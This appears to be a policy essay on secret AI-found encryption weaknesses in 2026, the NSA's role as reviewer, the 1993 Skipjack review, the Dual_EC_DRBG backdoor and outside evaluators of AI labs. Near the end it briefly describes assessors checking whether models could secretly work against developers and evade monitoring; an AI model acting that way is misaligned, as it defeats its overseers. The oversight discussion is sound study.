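On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists about an encryption threat: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse confirmed it affected algorithms in use but declined to name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This is consistent with an attack that only a state would have the resources to carry out.

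Whitehouse is the only official to have vouched for the mathematics so directly, and his agency, the NCSC, can call on people able to check it. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made it and why the details were secret to the NSA. His remarks show that a second government accepts the finding, but he did not say whether British cryptographers had worked through the proof or relied on the American assessment.

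Britain's NCSC still asks organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline isn't optional. The agency would probably have brought the date forward if it had expected working attacks within a year or two. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, which reduces the number of new messages at risk.

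### No known check from outside

Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Oracle and the AI developers, announced on the evening of 2 December that they strongly supported the government's guidance to upgrade, which most cryptographers had supported for years. The companies did not claim to have examined the discoveries. According to Sabah, the government had briefed the technology companies and they had asked for more detail, which suggests the briefings did not include everything they needed to check the discoveries.

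Cloudflare may have learned more than most. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company was moving its deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information." A company that protects a large part of the web wouldn't rush such a change without good reason. But Prince's announcement doesn't show whether Cloudflare's cryptographers saw the mathematics or only received a warning from someone who had.

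Independent experts had to interpret the government's wording. Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, called the NSA's statement "not business as usual". Joseph Hall, of the company Quantum Secure Encryption, thought officials were not saying that anything was broken. Both spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Because the findings are secret, outsiders can infer little about their seriousness from the lack of public evidence. CIRG's reassurance of 30 November doesn't help either, because it covers only the lattice papers.

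For a day or so, even specialist reporters couldn't tell whether the government was talking about those papers. Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that this was unclear, and MeriTalk presented the NSA's warning as following Anthropic's announcement. An unnamed US official told the Journal that the government meant a different discovery, and Whitehouse confirmed this the next day. The confusion continued on 4 December when, according to thezvi, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it. Elon Musk issued a warning early on Thursday 3 December and wrote on Friday that there was no immediate risk.

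### The reported request to pause

Several news organisations reported that the government asked for more than a warning. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Financial Times also described a milder option. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a report on the German site heise, says the NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with the agency. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

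A pause would leave any further weaknesses undiscovered, at least by these companies. With a small supervised team, the search would continue, and the NSA would probably see each result before almost anyone else. Sabah presents the two as alternatives in the same request, which may explain why the reports differ.

In their joint statement, the companies neither confirm nor deny the request. They say that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which AFP took to mean that the tests were continuing. That is a reasonable reading, but the companies could also have continued routine tests of new models while suspending the search for particular attacks. The White House circulated their statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised the cooperation between the companies and the government.

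| Point | Basis | Status on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Joint company statement; US agencies, without naming the companies | Confirmed |
| They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose | Joint company statement | Confirmed, but without dates |
| A discovery is valid | Whitehouse | Stated on the record, with no published evidence |
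| Britain learned of it from its US partner | Whitehouse | Confirmed |
| The government asked for a pause | New York Times, Financial Times, VandeHei | Not confirmed |
| The NSA wanted small teams working closely with it | Financial Times | Not confirmed |
| Google also reported progress | VandeHei | Not confirmed |
| Officials feared Chinese theft of the work | VandeHei | Not confirmed |

The three reports of a pause agree, but they may share sources, so they aren't necessarily independent confirmations. AFP asked the NSA about the request and got no immediate reply.

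### Early access under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. A separate order signed that month, Executive Order 14412, sets deadlines for government agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography. The most important systems must use it for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the transition.

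The White House discussed the early-access framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests measure, what result would worry officials or what happens to a model that does badly. Safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and Semafor acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But it defends the arrangement, arguing that the science of testing AI is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming, which could help with attack and defence and is worth keeping private.

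That is a sensible reason for the government to hide the answers to a hacking test, but not the rules. It could tell developers that it will test code-breaking ability, and tell the public what follows from a high score, without revealing how to break a code. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers. A foreign model with the same skill in mathematics would not be vetted.

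The framework may also come too late for findings like these. The companies discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and if VandeHei is right, they were discussing them with officials by the summer. A 30-day window before release might not have opened until months after the discovery. To learn of such findings in time, the government would need a rule that covers results as well as models and sets a deadline for reporting those results, but no public document contains one.

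The government's role may go well beyond the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which the public learned of because Anthropic announced it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If the government has refused other models, their developers have not said so.

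### The NSA as a reviewer

The best argument for government review is that few others could do it safely. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. That may be slightly too strong, since NIST's cryptographers have run the post-quantum competition for years. But the NSA has worked on codes for decades, often with methods academics have never seen, and it might recognise an attack that outsiders would think was new.

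The NSA also has more practice than an AI company at keeping secrets from foreign governments. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at, or a little below, the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can resist ordinary attackers but not espionage by a state. But sending the proof to the NSA doesn't remove it from the company's computers. Even if the company deleted the proof, someone who stole the model could ask it to find the weakness again.

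The government also has authority that a panel of academics lacks. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list the encryption methods they depend on, include post-quantum requirements in purchases and plan to replace hardware where necessary. Within days, several companies announced earlier deadlines. If users will upgrade because of an official warning, they may not need to see the attack.

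But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, which conflicts with this work. Its website lists this mission, "Signals Intelligence", next to "Cybersecurity". The signals intelligence side benefits when a foreign ministry keeps using weak encryption that the cybersecurity side is supposed to get Americans to stop using. Friends and rivals use many of the same methods, so the agency can't fully warn its own side without also warning the other.

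In December the NSA told the whole world to upgrade, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. This is some evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. But an agency could give this warning and still exploit the weaknesses, because upgrading doesn't protect messages it has already copied. A country that heard only a general warning may also take years longer to act than one that knew which method had failed. There is no public evidence that the NSA is using the discoveries in this way, though such use would probably be kept secret.

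The conflict matters most when the NSA gives advice on research and publication. If it asks a company to pause, it may be trying to keep China from learning of an attack, or to preserve one that it has used for years, and an outsider could not tell which from the request. Requiring small teams to coordinate with the agency would also give it new attacks before defenders elsewhere learned of them.

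Other countries depend on the NSA's choices too. The British government learned of the weaknesses through classified channels, but no official has said publicly which other governments received the details. A bank in Brazil and a hospital in Poland probably use the same public-key methods as their American counterparts. Both can adopt the public post-quantum standards, but upgrades are expensive and slow, and a hospital that doesn't know which method is weak can't tell which systems to replace first. The two companies that made the discoveries sell their products around the world, yet their statement mentions reports only to the US government.

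Neither company has explained why it reported to only one government and not, for example, to NIST's counterparts in Europe. US law on classified information or the companies' own security concerns may have left them little choice, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Still, a reviewer responsible to one country will naturally consider that country's systems first.

### Goldwasser's argument and the fear of theft

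Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who received the 2012 Turing Award, accepts secrecy about a dangerous result but rejects a slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust a cipher because it has survived determined attacks, so fewer attacks would give them less reason to trust it. She adds that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of companies, so if American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries will carry on, and defenders will learn of a weakness only after someone has used it.

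Goldwasser co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, which Fortune disclosed above her article. The company would benefit if readers concluded that the world needs more cryptography. She did not claim to have seen the secret discoveries and relied on the official statements to describe them. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her the next day in defence of their own testing. Her article supports their policy but provides no evidence about their findings.

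The opposing argument is that research can directly help an adversary. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. For example, if an American company finds a weakness this year that a foreign agency would have needed three years to find, and a spy steals the file, the agency gains almost three years. Defenders gain the same time only if they hear of the weakness and act on it.

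Much therefore depends on how soon others would find the weaknesses anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic, working separately, both found them within "recent months", which suggests that a strong enough model can find such weaknesses without unusual luck. Other developers' models will presumably be as strong soon. This supports Goldwasser's position, because a pause would then delay discovery only briefly, while governments are planning upgrades that run to 2030 and beyond. A pause in code-breaking research also wouldn't stop the models from getting better at mathematics in general.

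The risk of theft is a good reason to improve security before doing more of this work. A search by ten people on isolated computers exposes less than one that hundreds of employees can read about. The companies say they have already restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but no outsider has reported checking either measure. Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure is less helpful here because a spy can steal an unpublished discovery. If the Financial Times is right about the companies' security, giving fewer people and machines access would be better than stopping the research or continuing as before.

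### Would reviewers with security clearances help?

The government could give a few university cryptographers clearance to see classified information and show them the proofs. The cryptographers could check whether the weaknesses are real, estimate the cost of an attack and say whether the official advice is adequate. They could then publish a one-page answer that revealed none of the mathematics. This would give readers an assessment they don't have now, from people whose careers don't depend on the NSA or an AI company.

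The government could still effectively choose the reviewers, because it grants clearances, and it would normally decide what they may publish. Several members of CIRG work in Europe, and foreign cryptographers would have difficulty getting clearances. Some Americans might refuse clearances. A specialist who has seen a secret attack on elliptic curves could find it hard to publish later work on them, because officials might suspect that it draws on the secret.

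The government can also revoke a clearance. In August 2025 it revoked those of 37 officials, including Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and a leading expert on AI and cryptology. The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From NSA Official to Not Fire Top Mind* cites a New York Times report that there was no evidence of poor performance and that the NSA's acting director had asked for Nguyen to stay. Right-wing media had attacked Nguyen over the analysis of Russian interference in the 2016 election. An outside reviewer who contradicted the administration would have at least as much reason to worry about losing a clearance.

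Better terms could reduce these problems. A body other than the NSA could choose the panel, and the government could agree in advance to let the reviewers publish their verdict, any dissent and a statement of what they did not see. The companies could also publish a hash of each finding now, as Anthropic did for the software flaws it found, so that anyone could confirm when the findings are released that the panel had reviewed the same documents.

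Governments could argue for delaying that release for decades, because a mathematical weakness in an old encryption method still exposes every message recorded before users upgraded. A software flaw, by contrast, becomes fairly safe to publish once users have installed the fix. Until the release, the public would have to rely on the panel's judgement. The US government tried a similar arrangement in 1993, when it invited outside experts to examine Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed.

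## Skipjack: an invited review of a secret cipher, tested by later publication

In April 1993 the White House announced a chip, soon known as Clipper, that would scramble telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal permission. It used the NSA's secret cipher, Skipjack. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that only the designer knows how to exploit. President Clinton had directed officials to let "respected experts from outside the government" examine the cipher and publish their findings. Five experts did so that summer and found it strong. The government published the cipher in 1998, so we can compare their finding with those of researchers who later studied it openly. Nobody can yet do the same for the unpublished weaknesses of 2026.

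### How Clipper worked

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained the chip's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police tapping the line would read the serial number, get both halves of the chip's permanent key from the agencies, and use them to unlock the key for the call without having to break Skipjack.

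Anyone who knew how Skipjack worked could build a telephone that used it to talk to official Clipper telephones but sent no usable LEAF. The government gave this as a reason to keep the cipher secret.

### Five reviewers out of eleven

NIST chose whom to invite. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reported that NIST invited 11 experts, who had to obtain a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

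All five were qualified, but some had ties to the project or to the government. Sandia is a government-owned weapons laboratory. Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. Maher worked on AT&T's Clipper telephone before and during the review, as the reviewers disclosed in their report. AT&T had planned to use a different cipher, but according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government persuaded the company to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a significant number of the new telephones at over $1,000 each.

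On 2 June, almost three weeks before the reviewers first met, Denning told a federal advisory board that Clipper was an excellent approach and that the cipher should stay classified, according to minutes in the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board's *1993 Annual Report* (1994). Her support for the Clipper policy doesn't mean she would have overlooked a flaw in the cipher, but NIST needed to convince people who distrusted the policy, and the panel included no prominent opponent of it.

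### Six days of meetings

*SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the reviewers' work in some detail, including who did what. The reviewers met from 21 to 23 June and from 19 to 21 July at a classified research centre in Maryland, and worked separately in between. Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described its attempts to break the cipher, and other staff answered questions. The reviewers thought the staff were forthcoming.

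Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning refined and ran them at the NSA on the agency's Cray supercomputer, with help from its programmers. She also took suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not on the panel.

In one test, the reviewers looked for patterns in how keys and encrypted messages were related. They encrypted a fixed message, turned the result into the next key, and continued until the keys began to repeat in a loop. If a cipher behaves randomly and there are N possible keys, the loop should contain √(πN/8) keys on average. The *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993) reports an average of 20.4 over 5,000 trials with 2^10 keys, close to the expected 20.1. With 2^56 keys, the reviewers had time for only one trial. It gave a loop of 29 million keys where they expected 168 million, but a single trial can easily miss by that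 much, so they could conclude very little from it. They had no time to test larger sets of keys, and Skipjack has 2^80.

In another test, the reviewers encrypted 10,000 random messages and checked whether eight chosen bits of the output took every possible value about equally often. A random function would fail this test about 1% of the time. They ran the test 10,000 times, and Skipjack failed 0.87% of the runs. They also tried two suspicious keys, all zeros and all ones, and found nothing wrong with either. A bad cipher might well fail tests like these, but a cipher can pass them all and still be weak, because a skilled attacker looks for patterns peculiar to its design.

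Denning examined the design to see whether differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small change in a message affects its encrypted form, could recover a key faster than trying every key. The reviewers concluded that it could not, but published no details that would let a reader check their reasoning.

The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years, and that they had "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process." The NSA told them that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. Kent compared the cipher with others that protected classified data, with close help from Skipjack's designer. The review was therefore mostly an audit of the NSA's work, supplemented by some independent tests. An audit can reveal careless work, but it is poorly suited to finding a weakness that the agency wants to hide.

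### What the reviewers concluded

The reviewers' first conclusion was about the risk of an attacker trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the existing federal standard, so a search would take 2^24 times as long. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 36 years as breaking DES cost in 1993. The reviewers inferred that such a search would pose no significant risk for 30 to 40 years. Their arithmetic is right, but they assumed that breaking DES was infeasible in 1993, and their evidence was that nobody had demonstrated it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

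The second conclusion was that there was "no significant risk" of anyone breaking Skipjack by a shortcut. This is a strong statement after six days of meetings. The reviewers did not qualify it, though they had explained its basis a few pages earlier.

The reviewers' third conclusion combined a technical finding, that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret, with a policy judgement, that the design "must be classified" to protect law enforcement and national security. The President had asked them to assess the cipher's capabilities, and they couldn't determine by testing it whether the government was right to keep it secret.

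All three conclusions were about the cipher. The reviewers wrote that the security of a call also depended on the chips, the LEAF and the agencies holding the keys, and promised to cover these in a final report. Denning was still promising that report in February 1994, but it doesn't appear to have been published.

### How the government used the report

The reviewers dated their report 28 July. Denning presented it to the advisory board on 29 July, and NIST formally proposed Clipper's technology as a federal standard on 30 July.

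Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed Clipper, asked NIST for the panel's records. The group's lawyer reported the reply in *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993). NIST said it had not set up the panel to get advice, but had let experts satisfy themselves about the cipher "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace". It therefore argued that the law opening federal advisory panels to the public did not apply. NIST also said it had no records of the work, because everything had happened at the NSA. A panel can be honest even if the body that commissions it wants it to reassure people, but NIST's reply makes it hard to believe that the government was undecided about the cipher.

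The standard drew 298 comments from industry and individuals, and nearly all opposed it. The EFF had collected 225 of them by email, so the comments aren't a fair sample of public opinion. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher. NIST replied that the cipher had no trapdoors or known weaknesses. Others complained that they had too little technical information to comment properly, and part of NIST's answer was that independent experts had examined the cipher. A NIST fact sheet (1994) repeated the panel's findings but left out the panel's admission that it had relied heavily on the NSA.

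Some critics had asked for a different review from the start. Oliver Smoot, who represented computer manufacturers, told the advisory board in June 1993 that an independent panel of a broad range of American experts should examine both the cipher and the escrow process. William Murray, a consultant, wanted a public cipher like DES. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, which sold a competing product, told Gomes that the reviewers would see only part of the system and that there were "a million other places" to intercept a message.

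Denning answered the critics in a February 1994 message, reproduced in Corbet's *Re: Dorothy Denning at it again* (1994). She wrote that the five reviewers had unanimously found the cipher very strong, and that nothing could be concluded from the doubts of people who hadn't seen it, however expert they were. That is a fair reply to anyone who claimed to know that Skipjack was weak, but it doesn't answer those who said they had no way to know. Secrecy prevented them from confirming her opinion as well as from finding a flaw.

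### Blaze's finding

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow mechanism without knowing how Skipjack worked. The NSA had invited him to its headquarters and given him a card containing a newer chip with the same escrow feature. It asked only that he experiment with the card, and it agreed to let him publish his findings.

Blaze wanted to know what stopped someone from using the cipher without sending a valid LEAF. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a LEAF that passed a check. But the chip didn't have the sender's permanent key, so it couldn't verify that the LEAF contained the key for the call. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the call's key and other data. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a cheat could feed random LEAFs to a chip until one passed, then send that one. The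 other party's chip would accept it and the call would be encrypted as usual, but police who decoded the LEAF would get a useless key.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, quoted Blaze's draft to show that nobody could use the trick to read other people's messages. The draft also said that finding a LEAF took 28 minutes, too long for ordinary telephone calls. NIST added that government researchers had known and accepted that users could defeat the feature with enough trouble. It said a criminal would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the message a second time. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to doubt that Clipper would catch many criminals.

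Blaze had not contradicted the five reviewers. He told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw would not let a third party break a coded conversation, but would let two people have one that the police couldn't unscramble. But his finding weakened the reviewers' case for secrecy. They had argued that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices that defeated the escrow feature, and Blaze had shown that an official chip could be used to do this while the cipher was still secret.

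Critics on the Cypherpunks mailing list, where privacy activists discussed encryption, argued over whether the panel should have found the flaw. When someone pointed out that Denning had examined only the cipher, Graham Toal replied that this exposed the review's terms as a sham (*Re: News Flash: Clipper Bug?*, 1994). "Sham" seems too harsh, because the reviewers had said that the rest of the system was still being designed and had postponed judgement on it. But the Secretary of Commerce approved the standard in February 1994, on NIST's recommendation, without waiting for their final report. People deciding whether to buy a Clipper telephone could easily mistake the experts' approval of Skipjack for approval of the whole system, even though nobody outside the government had published a full review of it.

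### What open researchers found in 1998

The government published Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after abandoning Clipper. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), their first notes from several hours of analysis. The group included Adi Shamir and Orr Dunkelman, who commented on Anthropic's AES paper 28 years later.

Skipjack encrypts a message in 32 rounds, using 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. Within about a week the group had broken a variant that lacked just three of the 320. Their note, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), describes an attack that needs 512 messages of the attacker's choosing and about a million steps, which a laptop could do in moments. But nobody used this variant, and the attack doesn't work on the real cipher.

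The group then attacked the real design with one round removed. It looked for changes in a message and in the output that could never occur together, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for changes in a message that are likely to produce a particular change in the output. An attacker guesses part of the key and uses it to work inwards from the ends of the cipher. If the guess leads to an impossible combination, it must be wrong, and the attacker discards it. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, showed that this method recovers the key of a 31-round version faster than trying all 2^80 keys.

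The attack did not break Skipjack, because it stops one round short of the full cipher. Even against the shortened version, it is a break only in the cryptographers' sense and may not be practical. It doesn't disprove the five reviewers' claim that nobody would find a shortcut against the full cipher.

It did reveal how small the safety margin was against this method. The best attacks on AES with a large advantage over trying every key reach seven of its ten rounds, while this attack reached 31 of Skipjack's 32. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed and added no more, or it may have been lucky. The public couldn't have asked which in 1993, because the reviewers said only that there was no significant risk. Someone deciding whether to use a cipher for 30 years would want to know that it can be attacked with one round removed.

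The secret review seems to have reached the right answer about the full cipher, but that doesn't make it as good as open review. The five reviewers had only a few weeks and relied on a single source of information, and no outsiders checked their reasoning. If the NSA had overlooked or hidden a subtle weakness, they might well have written the same report. After publication, anyone could choose a method, spend years on it and show the result to others. Outsiders can say the panel did well only because the cipher was published.

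### Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2014 review of NIST

Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on its flaws. In 2006 NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method the NSA had promoted, in its guidance on generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step, it calculates sP to get the next secret number and sQ to get the output, dropping 16 bits from the output. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover sQ and multiply it by e. The result is sP, which gives them the next secret number and so all later output.

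Unlike Skipjack, which had been secret but apparently sound, Dual_EC_DRBG was public and probably sabotaged. Whoever chose its two points could have known e. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the method. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST advised people to stop using the method.

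NIST then asked its outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the agency developed cryptographic standards. The committee appointed seven experts, including Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of RSA, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who could not have joined the 1993 panel because the government had barred foreigners from seeing Skipjack. Two others had taken part in the Clipper debate. Vint Cerf had told the advisory board in 1993 that the cipher should be public. Steve Lipner, then a member of that board, had suggested that the Skipjack reviewers also examine the boxes police would use to decrypt calls.

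In July 2014 the committee published its recommendations with a separate opinion from each of the seven members. Readers could see where the experts differed and how strongly each felt, which they could not do with the unanimous 1993 report. Rivest thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG to leak users' keys to itself. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

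This review was not wholly independent of NIST either, since the agency's director appoints the committee's members. But the experts could criticise both NIST and the NSA in public and explain their reasons, because the method was public. They still could not force the NSA to reveal whether it knew e.

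## Who should choose and pay: current programmes, rules and evidence

When NIST recruited the Skipjack panel in 1993, outsiders learned that it had invited 11 experts and that six had declined. Developers that quote outside experts today seldom say how many others they asked. Developers also pick the reviewers in nearly all the programmes that began in autumn 2026. A field experiment on pollution audits in India provides some evidence about which other arrangements work.

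### What a quoted endorsement is worth

Suppose a developer makes an unsound claim, and each of ten experts would approve it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.7^10, about 3%, so a developer that keeps asking has about a 97% chance of getting at least one approval. On average it needs between three and four attempts, and none of the experts has to be dishonest. If the developer had to choose one reviewer in advance and publish the verdict, the chance of an approval would be only 30%.

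Suppose the same experts would approve a sound claim 90% of the time, and a reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being sound. An approval from a reviewer fixed in advance should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. An approval from whichever of the ten experts approved the claim should raise it only to 51%, because a developer with an unsound claim could nearly always find one too. Quoting several experts helps less than it seems to, because an unsound claim would still get three or more approvals 62% of the time.

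The full list of verdicts is far more informative than a press release quoting three experts who approved, because the release would look the same whether eight of the ten experts approved or only three. The claim is almost certainly sound in the first case and unsound in the second.

Real experts' judgments aren't independent of each other, since experts read the same papers and talk to each other. This makes it harder for a developer to find a lone supporter, but it also makes ten approvals weaker evidence. Developers also don't pick experts at random. A developer that knows the field well may get approval from the first expert it asks, so choosing the reviewer in advance helps much more if somebody else makes the choice.

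Developers could remove most of the doubt by naming everyone they asked, including those who declined, and stating what each person saw and concluded. CIRG's bare list of 21 members doesn't meet this standard. Reviewers would also need contracts that let them say they were asked. Declining shouldn't count as a rejection, since people also decline because they are busy or dislike the confidentiality terms.

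### When the developer chooses and pays

Letting the developer choose and pay the reviewer is the quickest arrangement to set up, and it costs the public nothing. Developers are also more willing to open their files to someone they picked. The main weakness is that a developer can select a sympathetic reviewer, who then has a fee and future contracts to protect.

The US government's current policy leaves the choice of reviewer to the companies. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised technical controls to monitor its models and stop them from hacking other people's systems, an internal team to check the controls, an outside assessment, and a board committee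 to receive the reports. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on the outside assessment, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time may therefore have no finished standards to audit against for a month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

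Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September, eleven days before the accord. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture's staff will test the models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's, and may also evaluate other developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent, but thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

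Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained to use it. A damaging report on Claude would make it harder for Accenture to sell those services.

On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that it should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators, some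 of whom may compete with Accenture for this work, but the condition is sensible. How much harm such a conflict does also depends on what Accenture is asked to judge. It knows how businesses use AI, which would help it judge whether a safeguard interferes with ordinary work. Its judgement of whether Claude is safe to sell is less reliable, because it profits from those sales.

### OpenAI's four assessors

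OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations later in the autumn. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will separately assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend, and monitoring. Both will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but its role is closer to consulting than to external review because the work is chiefly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

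Depending on the task, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than most outside testers get. But WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many researchers think the company has fallen well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

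OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It can also redact confidential information before the assessors publish.

Restrictions on conversation have mattered more since October, when OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. One was Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report, says that Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and it disputes that it is turning away from outside assessors. Outsiders can't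 tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, an assessor will learn less from interviews, whatever the contract allows.

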